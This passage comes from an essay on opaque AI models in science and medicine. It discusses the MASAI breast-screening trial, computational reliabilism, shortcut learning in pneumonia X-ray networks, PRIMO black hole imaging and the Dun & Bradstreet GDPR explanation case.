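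### What the network did and what radiologists did

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The control group had this double reading without AI. A computer randomly assigned each woman to a group after her images were taken. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

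In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were told to look at the images before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women whose examinations were in roughly the top 1% for risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

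At least one radiologist looked at every examination, and radiologists made every decision to recall. They often disagreed with the software's risk ratings, recalling only 39% of the women in the highest-risk category.

### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. A year later, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The brackets in the table contain 95% confidence intervals.

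| Outcome | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | ratio 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

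Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers than those in the control group and raised only seven more false alarms, with a little over half as many readings. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early can make treatment easier, but screening also leads to treatment of some cancers that would never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (slow-growing ones that have not invaded the surrounding tissue) than the control group, though it had nine more of intermediate grade.

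The trial's results for interval cancers are good evidence that AI-supported reading does not miss many more cancers, but not that it misses fewer. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so it narrowly met that standard. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

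Gommers and colleagues also report a higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% against 73.8%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Two random groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more. Chance may explain some of the difference, but radiologists with AI probably also found cancers that would otherwise have come to light more than two years later, or never. Each such cancer raises the sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. The published results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

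### Who the results apply to

The women were aged 40 to 80 and attended four sites in southwest Sweden. The sites used one make of mammography machine and one version of the software, and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, read the mammograms. The trial also tested radiologists working with the network, not the network alone. If radiologists had recalled every woman with a score of 10, they would have recalled 7.2% of the group instead of 2.1%.

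*Augmentation or erosion?* gives an interim ratio of 1.2 for cancers found among the first 80,033 women, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.5. The ratio later rose to 1.29. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this might reflect radiologists learning to work with the software during the trial, though the intervals are wide enough for chance to explain the rise.

Results from other countries are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the increases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other prospective studies and gets a ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but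 advises against using the figure because the studies addressed different questions. In one, for example, AI replaced one of the two radiologists.

### Computational reliabilism

Nobody had to explain Transpara to get these results, and they are the kind of grounds for belief that Durán and Formanek had in mind when they proposed computational reliabilism as an alternative to surveying the computational steps. In the current version, set out in *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026), a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time, which requires people to build, use and maintain it in accordance with a range of "reliability indicators".

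The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose espresso example Durán and Formanek quote. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

Durán holds that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record. A reliable system would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A thermometer stuck at 37 °C has a perfect record if nurses have used it only on healthy people, but it would miss every fever. A track record is evidence of a propensity only if the past cases were varied enough to expose such a fault.

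Being right "most of the time" is too weak a standard for screening. Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had a cancer that was found at screening or in the next two years, so a program that always answered "no cancer" would be right for more than 99% of them. Durán acknowledges that Humphreys had noticed this kind of problem, where errors are too rare to affect the statistics but still serious. The natural solution is to judge each kind of error separately, as the MASAI researchers did with false alarms and interval cancers.

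Durán sorts the reliability indicators into three types.

*Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates, careful handling of data and a history of successful use. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of bugs its makers had missed through inadequate testing.

*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the system uses sound concepts, theories and expert knowledge. In MASAI, for example, laboratory examination of tissue determined who had cancer, and cancer is a category with a firm basis in biology.

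*Social construction of reliability* is the process by which a community debates, replicates and accepts results. For example, after a system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, doctors warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses. The debate helped establish which patients should not take it.

In the chapter's preprint, Durán (2025) argues that technical performance and sound scientific practice are both necessary but not sufficient. He admits he has no general way to weigh the indicators or resolve conflicts between them, so his account does not specify how much evidence is enough. A randomised trial helps because it gives a numerical estimate of the outcome that matters, with an interval around it. Where a trial is impossible, as with images of black holes, scientists have to look for support from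 independent methods.

### From a reliable result to a decision

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine with an imagined system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, its users are justified in believing that a dose is right, even when no one can follow the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot remove opacity. If a second program produces a picture of what the first one is doing, the doctor has to trust that picture, and the second program may be just as opaque. Yet they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it. The MASAI results support the claim that transparency is not required, at least for the outcomes the trial measured.

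A doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once as a precaution. Another, also out of caution, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both may accept the prediction, so its reliability cannot settle which of them is right. Smart, James and colleagues make the related objection that a model's reliability does not by itself morally justify deploying it where the stakes are high. Reliability also does not settle whether a patient is owed reasons for a decision about her.

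### Drugs that work by unknown mechanisms

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on evidence that these drugs work. London thinks they should judge diagnostic models the same way and not give up accuracy for an explanation.

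Medicine also has good reason to distrust explanations that nobody has tested. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s giving them drugs to suppress the irregular beats seemed sensible. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two such drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

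The comparison with drugs works less well after a trial. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in Malmö and in Seoul, but a model's performance depends on the machine that took the image, and the manufacturer can change the model with an update. This is a difference of degree, since drugs can also stop working, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. But doctors usually know to test for resistance, while with an opaque model they may not know what to look for.

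### A face classifier with impressive accuracy

Durán tests his own view on a system that did well by the usual technical measure, AUC. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network learned to label the faces "criminal" or "non-criminal" and scored an AUC of 0.954. This means that if someone picks one photo from each group at random, the network gives the "criminal" one the higher score about 95% of the time. Durán treats this striking result as classifying 95% of faces correctly, which is not quite the same thing.

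Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels shuffled at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the two sets of photos differed, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington pointed out that the non-criminals in the published examples seem to be smiling slightly and the criminals do not.

Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, however accurate the network was. Crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any established knowledge about them. This conclusion is a problem for his definition. If the network had been right about most faces wherever people used it, it would have met his requirement that outputs be true most of the time, yet Durán would still deny that it justified belief.

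He could avoid the difficulty by treating the indicators as evidence of reliability rather than as part of what reliability is. The network then fails for a simpler reason. Its success on 1,850 photos from particular sources is poor evidence that it would succeed on others, and the lack of any plausible link between faces and crime weakens that evidence further.

About 40% of the photos showed people labelled as criminals. The share is much lower in most settings, so even a network that kept its accuracy would be a bad guide there. Suppose police used a network that correctly classified 95% of people who had committed a crime and 95% of people who hadn't. Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 had committed a crime, it would flag 95 of the 100 but also 495 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six accusations would be false.

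Grote, Genin and Sullivan argue in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that indicators such as expert approval and a history of successful use are evidence of reliability only in a field with settled standards, which machine learning often disrupts. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give a computer's estimate of risk. In such fields, computational reliabilism may presuppose the agreement it is supposed to provide. Breast screening is an easier case because radiologists already agreed on what counts as a missed cancer.

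### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Grote and colleagues describe shortcut learning, in which a model gets good results by relying on features that predict the answer only in some settings. John Zech and colleagues measured a case of it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but fell to 0.815 (interval 0.745 to 0.885) on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

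In the training data, an X-ray's source was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so roughly nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. A program that used only the source of each X-ray would have scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

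This shows that the network could have used the clue, but not that it did. To test that, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which the two sources had either equal rates of pneumonia or a tenfold difference. With equal rates, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from its own sources. With the tenfold difference, it did better on X-rays from its own sources but not on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the hospital clue inflated the original score.

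The network had looked reliable in the usual test on new examples because those examples came from the same two places as the old ones and contained the same clue. A shortcut like this would not undermine the benefit MASAI measured in southwest Sweden, since the trial compared real outcomes for women at the same sites, but it could prevent the benefit from appearing elsewhere.

### Reliable for which cases?

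The pneumonia network was reliable for X-rays from two sources but less reliable for X-rays in general, so a claim of reliability has to specify a class of cases. Every patient belongs to many classes, and reliability may differ between them. Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers overall with AI, but they found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see (31 with AI and 40 without). The ratio of 0.77 has a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.23, so radiologists using AI may be worse at finding these cancers, or the difference may be due to chance.

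Narrowing the class of examinations makes the evidence more relevant to the patient but leaves less of it. The narrowest class contains only her own examination, so the reading is either right or wrong and there is no meaningful accuracy rate. Philosophers call the question of which class to use the generality problem.

Grote and colleagues discuss a reply by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who holds that a system needs to be reliable only over a range of cases similar to the one at hand. The range must be large enough that a correct answer is not an accident. This seems right, but someone still has to decide which similarities matter. Medical knowledge can help. It gives reasons to look separately at dense breasts or different types of tumour, but not at women born on a particular day of the week.

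Durán accepts that reliability may be local. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. This disagreement shows that hospitals could not assume the American record applied to them, though it does not prove that the system was wrong.

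### When reliability lapses

A system can also stop being reliable at the same hospital. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, whose early symptoms became less useful for prediction as the virus mutated. New scanners or a change in who attends screening could have a similar effect. The usual remedy is to update the model, but Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that this creates "update opacity", where doctors who have learned when to trust a model may not be able to tell how an update has changed it. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0, and Gommers and colleagues published its main result more than three years after the last woman joined. A clinic that buys a later version is relying on a model the trial did not test.

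Opacity makes these lapses hard to foresee. Someone who knows how an espresso machine works can predict that hard water will eventually clog it, but nobody understands Transpara well enough to predict which change to a scanner would cause it to make errors. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises the related objection that an instrument's reliability cannot be separated from its internal features. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity in medical models matters where it could stop them working in new settings, or makes it harder for doctors to combine their own judgment with the model's output.

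The best reply is that users do not need to foresee a failure if they can detect it quickly by monitoring the system after deployment. How quickly they can detect it depends on what they monitor. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and its detection rate falls from 6.4 to 5.0 per 1,000, losing the whole advantage seen in MASAI. It would find 50 cancers a year instead of 64. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about eight, so one bad year would not be clear evidence of a problem. After four years the clinic would have found 200 cancers instead of 256, which chance could hardly explain. A rise in interval cancers would probably take longer to detect, because they are rarer and take up to two years to appear.

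Risk scores give a much faster warning. ScreenPoint had calibrated Transpara to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% got one. If that share suddenly rose to 10% after a clinic replaced its scanner, 1,000 examinations would be enough to show that something had changed, and the clinic could go back to double reading while it investigated. The clinic could not tell from the scores whether the network had become less accurate, and accuracy could fall without the share changing.

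Before installing an update, a clinic could also run the new version on stored mammograms from women whose outcomes it knows. To keep a fair comparison going, it could randomly select a small share of women to have their mammograms read without AI. These precautions make it reasonable to keep relying on an opaque model, but they cost money and take staff time, which reduces the savings that make such models attractive.

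### Would looking inside have caught the failure sooner?

Grote and colleagues describe a well-known success for explanation tools. A network seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but a tool that highlights the parts of an image that influence the output showed that the network was relying on snow in the background. They also warn that such tools can be wrong, disagree with one another, and be deliberately manipulated.

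Durán and Jongsma argue that an explanation tool may itself be opaque, but such a tool can still be useful. By their own standard, an opaque tool can justify belief if it is reliable. Researchers can test its reliability by training networks to use a known shortcut and checking whether the tool finds it.

For the chest X-rays, looking inside the network would have helped only partly. Zech and colleagues used a highlighting tool on the network that identified the source of an X-ray. On some images it highlighted a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But many other regions also revealed the source. If the pneumonia network had used a slight difference in how the lungs looked on different machines, the tool would have highlighted the lungs, which might well have reassured a doctor. The test in Indiana was more dependable. Comparing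 the two sources would have given the quickest warning, because pneumonia was about 30 times as common in one as in the other.

In another case, inspecting the model was clearly the better check. Durán's preprint discusses work by Rich Caruana and colleagues on models that predict how dangerous pneumonia will be for a patient. The models rated patients with asthma as low risk. This was accurate for the hospital records because doctors had given those patients more intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers noticed the problem because one model trained on the records consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk. Testing the models at another hospital might not have exposed the mistake, since doctors there probably also give patients with asthma extra care. A randomised trial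 could have exposed it, but only by sending some patients with asthma home.

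## Opaque simulations and learned models in black hole imaging

In 2019, the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a network of radio telescopes around the world, published the first image of a black hole, in the galaxy M87. The image shows a bright ring around a dark centre. From Earth, the ring looks about as large as an orange on the Moon. Nobody had another picture to compare the image with, and astronomers cannot follow up a black hole the way the MASAI researchers followed up the women they screened.

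### Why the recordings fit many images

Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the brightness of the source varies in stripes of a particular width and direction. Telescopes that are farther apart measure narrower stripes. With measurements for every width and direction, astronomers could calculate the image exactly by reversing a Fourier transform. But the EHT had telescopes at only five locations when it made the recordings in 2017, so most of the measurements are missing.

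Infinitely many images fit the EHT's recordings, as Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I*. A row of four pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose one measurement gives the total brightness, 10, and another gives the first pixel minus the second plus the third minus the fourth, which is 2. The rows (3, 2, 3, 2), (6, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 6, 4) and (1, 4, 5, 0) all fit both measurements exactly.

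An imaging algorithm chooses among them by adding an assumption about what images are likely. If it prefers small differences between neighbouring pixels, it will choose (3, 2, 3, 2) from the four rows. If it prefers compact sources, it will choose (6, 4, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 6, 4). Some of the EHT's algorithms look for the image that minimises

misfit to the recordings + λ × penalty,

where the penalty grows as the image becomes rougher or more spread out, and λ sets its weight.

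An algorithm's assumptions might produce a feature that is not in the sky. The EHT team therefore ran several algorithms with many different settings and trusted only the features that kept appearing. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), the team also tried some of the algorithms on artificial recordings of discs and double blobs, to check that they did not turn everything into a ring. The ring in M87 passed these tests, but the bright spots on it moved when the settings changed, so the team did not trust them.

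The recordings also contain a more direct sign of a ring. As the distance between telescopes increases, the signal falls almost to zero and then rises again, as it would for a ring. If the first minimum is at a separation of b billion wavelengths, a thin ring has a diameter of about

42 × (3.75 / b) microarcseconds.

The minimum is at about 3.75, which gives 42 microarcseconds.

### How PRIMO reconstructs an image

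PRIMO replaces the general preferences with patterns learned from simulated black holes. It works as follows:

1. Medeiros and colleagues ran 30 simulations of hot, magnetised gas falling towards a black hole. The simulations differ in the density of the electrons, their temperature and the strength of the magnetic field. Each supplied 1,024 snapshots, for a total of 30,720.
2. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds a short list of patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate the snapshots. The first pattern looks like the average snapshot, the second makes the ring thicker or thinner, and later ones add finer detail. Twenty patterns account for 99% of the variation.
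3. PRIMO treats the unknown image as a weighted sum of these patterns, I = u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a₂₀u₂₀, which it can also resize, rotate or mirror.
4. It works out what the telescopes would have recorded from such an image and compares this with the real recordings. It then varies the weights at random, millions of times, and favours those that fit better. The result is a range of images that fit.

In the simulations, coarse and fine structure are correlated, so the measurements astronomers have carry some information about the ones they lack. Kazunori Akiyama, who works on the EHT's images, told Scientific American that PRIMO's developers were using "a different assumption for what kind of image is likely".

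This assumption greatly affects the estimated thickness of the ring. In *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO*, Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023) report a diameter of 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds, within the earlier range of 39 to 45, and a thickness of only 9.6 microarcseconds, or about 23% of the diameter. Earlier algorithms could show only that the thickness was no more than about half the diameter. A thinner ring could allow a better estimate of the black hole's mass, once astronomers have worked out how the ring's diameter relates to the size of the black hole's shadow.

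The four-pixel example also shows the danger of relying on simulations. Suppose that the last two pixels are dark in every simulated row. Then (6, 4, 0, 0) is the only row that fits both the simulations and the measurements. But if the real source is (0, 0, 6, 4), the program will return a wrong image that matches the measurements perfectly.

### When an opaque method can be relied on

PRIMO doesn't use a deep network, and its method is fairly easy to understand. Other teams have proposed deep networks for the same work, partly because the EHT takes so long to analyse its recordings. The EHT published images from its 2018 observations of M87 in 2024, and a planned expansion would eventually let it observe all year round.

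The philosophers Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could use such networks without being able to explain them. Their first example is a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. More than 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on these then found 2,487 more candidates. Astronomers looked at the candidates and confirmed 1,701. They didn't need to know how the network had picked out a candidate, because they could see for themselves whether it was an asteroid trail.

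From cases like this, Doboszewski and Elder draw four conditions:

- **Varied training data.** The examples should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- **Bias tracking.** Users should study how their choices could distort the results, and keep doing so as they apply the method to new cases.
- **Benchmarks.** Users should first test the method where other methods have already given answers.
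- **Independent agreement.** The results should match those of independent methods.

A study in cosmology shows how much a model can depend on its training data. Researchers trained a model to estimate the density of matter in the universe from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, and it was accurate to within 10%. But a model trained on one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Nobody could easily tell which of the patterns the models had learned did not carry over.

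Doboszewski and Elder think varied training data, bias tracking and benchmarks are enough when astronomers observe a familiar black hole again at a familiar resolution. Astronomers can check whether a surprising change is real by running an older algorithm. For sharper images or new physical conditions, they have no benchmark, so they also need independent agreement. When a method meets these requirements, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand that it be explainable. Their view is close to Durán's computational reliabilism but more specific about what astronomers should check.

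Astronomers are still cautious about any discovery that rests mainly on machine learning. They have been overconfident with other methods too. In 2014, the BICEP2 team reported signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, but later work did not confirm them.

### The simulations of Sagittarius A*

Doboszewski and Elder worry most about the opacity of the simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers used these simulations to interpret the image of it that the EHT published in 2022, for instance to infer how gas flows into the black hole. The EHT did not use them to make the image.

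The EHT team compared the simulations with 11 observed properties of Sagittarius A*. Five, such as the size of the source, came from the EHT's own recordings, four came from other observations, and two concerned how much the source varies over time.

None of the standard simulations passed all 11 tests. Two simulations passed the nine tests that did not measure variability, whichever program the team used to run them. The team also ran simulations with less standard assumptions, such as gas supplied by the winds of nearby stars. Six of these passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran it for longer.

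The team could not tell whether the simulations left out some physics, one of the 11 properties had been measured or applied incorrectly, or the numerical method predicted one of those properties badly. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the simulations are opaque in Winsberg's sense, meaning that nobody fully understands which of their features explain their successes and failures. Simulations of M87 are less troubling in this respect because a clear group of them matches the observations.

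Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge that a failed test does not by itself make a simulation opaque. Some of the uncertainty here does not come from opacity. If one of the observations is wrong, the team would not find the mistake in the simulation even if they understood every line of it. But opacity makes the search harder, because the team cannot trace which assumption affects which result. No machine learning was involved here, but a network trained on these simulations would inherit their faults, however well people understood the network.

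### Are the checks on PRIMO independent?

Agreement between two imaging methods is weak evidence if they share a mistake, as it is with two proof checkers. Suppose an astronomer thinks a ring is equally likely to be thin or thick. One method gives the result "thin" for 95% of thin rings and 20% of thick ones, so that result raises the probability of a thin ring to 83%. A second method, trained mostly on thin rings, also gives "thin" for 95% of thin rings, but it does so for 80% of thick ones, so the same result raises the probability to only 54%.

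PRIMO is better protected than the second method because its training images include thick rings. Medeiros and colleagues also compared how much each pattern's weight could vary before and after they used the recordings. The recordings narrowed this range considerably for the early patterns, including the one that controls thickness, but much less for the later patterns, so the finer details depend more on the simulations.

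This comparison cannot show whether the real source looks like any sum of the 20 patterns. Medeiros and colleagues tested PRIMO on a simulated black hole that spins more slowly than those in the training set, and PRIMO recovered the main features. But the test image came from the same kind of simulation, so PRIMO could pass this test even if all such simulations share a mistake.

Doboszewski and Elder also describe a more independent test, which used patterns derived from random blobs instead of black holes. The method could still reconstruct images of black holes, but it needed more patterns. This is a drawback with so few telescopes, because many combinations of a larger set may fit the recordings equally well. The physics in the simulations therefore helps narrow down the combinations that fit, as recordings from more telescopes would have done.

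Doboszewski and Elder doubt that PRIMO can easily count as independent of the EHT's earlier methods. PRIMO uses the same 2017 recordings, and its simulations assume a black hole mass derived partly from the 2019 image. The assumed mass is probably a minor problem, since PRIMO can change the size of its image by a factor of six. A more serious problem is that Medeiros and colleagues cite the earlier evidence for a ring as a reason to train on black hole simulations at all. PRIMO's ring is therefore weak additional evidence that there is a ring.

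The evidence for the ring's diameter is good, since PRIMO's value agrees with earlier algorithms and with the direct calculation from the signal's first minimum. The thickness has less support, because earlier algorithms agree only that it is at most about half the diameter, and a ring twice as thick as PRIMO's would also satisfy that limit. Observations with more telescopes would be a better test, because PRIMO's image can be used to predict what each new pair of telescopes should record.

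Doboszewski and Elder also advise against relying on details finer than the telescopes can resolve. PRIMO can produce such details, and Medeiros and colleagues published a version of their image blurred to remove them. *Theoretical Foundation of Black Hole Image Reconstruction using PRIMO* (Psaltis, Özel and colleagues, 2024) sets a limit below which no method, with or without machine learning, can infer structure from the recordings. The problem is worse at every scale for Sagittarius A*, because the real source may fall outside the range covered by the training set.

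### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Even a reliable image does not explain why the ring looks as it does. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is usually link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Many people assume instead that scientists must understand a model before they can understand the world through it.

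Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of coins on a checkerboard. There are two types of coin, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are its own type. A coin with eight neighbours, for example, stays if three of them match it and moves if only two do. Although this threshold is low, the board ends up segregated.

Anyone can understand this model completely, but it shows only that mild preferences *could* cause segregation, not that they do in real cities. Showing that they do requires evidence about why people move. Researchers gathered some only about 20 years later, with limited results. The explanation is the same whether someone runs the model with coins or with a computer program they cannot read.

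Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence linking it to its subject | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma from photographs of skin | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
| Predicts 78 diseases from medical records | Mixed: it may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests | That such prediction is possible, and which correlations to investigate |
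| Guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Weak: it picks up grooming and the way people pose | Very little about the origins of sexual orientation |

When given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, the last network correctly told which was which 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but grooming has nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan argues that opacity cannot explain why people learn so much more from the first network, since all three are equally opaque.

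The comparison supports Sullivan's claim that evidence about the link matters a great deal. Looking inside a model still matters, because that is sometimes how people get this evidence. Sullivan mentions highlighting tools like the one that revealed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow. She also accepts that someone who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would gain little understanding from it.

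Doboszewski and Elder raise a different objection to Sullivan, who treats a model as a representation of its subject. They think an imaging algorithm is better seen as a tool for drawing inferences. For example, CLEAN, an older algorithm, builds an image out of blurred points of light but does not represent a black hole as a set of points. On this view, users should check whether the tool gives correct images, not whether it resembles a black hole. The objection works well for CLEAN but less well for PRIMO, whose patterns come from simulations that do represent black holes. The evidence that those simulations resemble the real gas, which is the kind of evidence Sullivan asks for, is incomplete for Sagittarius A*.

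### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Opacity matters less if scientists use a model only to get ideas. The philosopher Eamon Duede distinguishes between using an opaque model to find a hypothesis and using it to justify one. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) summarises and agrees with Duede's argument that opacity is not a worry in the first case if scientists then justify the hypothesis without the model.

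The search for asteroids fits this description because astronomers confirmed the trails themselves. The Riemann proof, which Claude helped find and other programs checked, also fits. PRIMO's measurement of the ring's thickness does not, because the justification for the number depends on PRIMO and the simulations.

Astronomers can also put the same result to either use. Before announcing that a particular object is an asteroid, they can look at its trail. To estimate how many asteroids there are, they also need to know how many trails the network missed, which they can't learn from the trails it found. They could estimate the number missed by having people search a random sample of the images.

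### Who can answer for the result?

Koskinen is concerned with the use of opaque models for justification. In a large collaboration, no scientist can check everything that colleagues contribute, so scientists have to trust one another. Koskinen distinguishes this trust from mere reliance. A climber relies on a rope and is disappointed if it breaks, but a scientist whose colleague invents data has been betrayed, because the colleague was responsible for being honest and careful.

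Many philosophers think that science depends on trust of this kind, backed by training, peer review and records that others can inspect. This trust extends to instruments, because a biologist who doesn't understand a microscope can trust the people who designed it. But Humphreys's essential opacity undermines this trust. Koskinen argues that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for a network's results if nobody can fully grasp how it reaches them.

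Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a network might together count as one responsible agent, but the scientist could not monitor the network's part of the work. For example, researchers designed a small, brightly coloured sticker that makes image classifiers label almost any scene "toaster". A scientist would notice that mistake but might miss a subtler one. Koskinen also thinks that Durán and Formanek's defence of reliable algorithms leaves the problem unsolved, because it justifies relying on a network without giving scientists anyone to trust.

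This identifies a real gap, but requiring a full understanding of the workings seems too strict. Drug companies answer for drugs whose mechanisms nobody knows, and climate scientists answer for programs so large that no one understands all the code. Colleagues mostly need someone who can answer for the choice of training data, the tests, and the decision to use the method in this case. Medeiros and colleagues can explain why they used 20 patterns and which features of their image the recordings do not require. Nobody can answer in the same way for what a deep network learned in training, such as treating one kind of error as less serious than another, unless someone has tested for it.

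Ratti takes a similar middle position on control. People still use judgment to define the problem, select the data and decide how to measure success. For example, a medical team may have to choose between a data set that represents poorer areas and one with fewer gaps in its records. It must also decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

How much control scientists lose depends on what they want to do. In cancer research, a network may use so many features that biologists cannot work out from it which molecules act on which others, so they cannot use it to explain how a tumour develops. They can still use it to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its classes with laboratory and clinical measurements. This is a problem for Sullivan's view, because good evidence that the classes are real would still not show biologists the mechanism.

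Ratti also sees influence in the other direction. Biologists have long aimed to explain mechanisms, but networks are much better at prediction and classification than at explaining mechanisms. A laboratory that adopts networks has a reason to ask more of the questions they can answer, and it may gradually give up other questions without anyone deciding that they matter less.

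## A refused phone contract and the explanation the law requires

A customer refused because of an automated score usually can't check it by running another algorithm, as astronomers can when they doubt an image, and has to ask for the reasons. An Austrian woman, known in the court papers as CK, asked for them after a mobile phone operator refused her a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments.

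Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score indicating very good credit, so the refusal made even less sense. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It still told her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered that the company had done enough. CK went to court over this, and the Viennese judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose to her. The CJEU answered in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

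### The rights at issue

The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand that a human intervene, and she can give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

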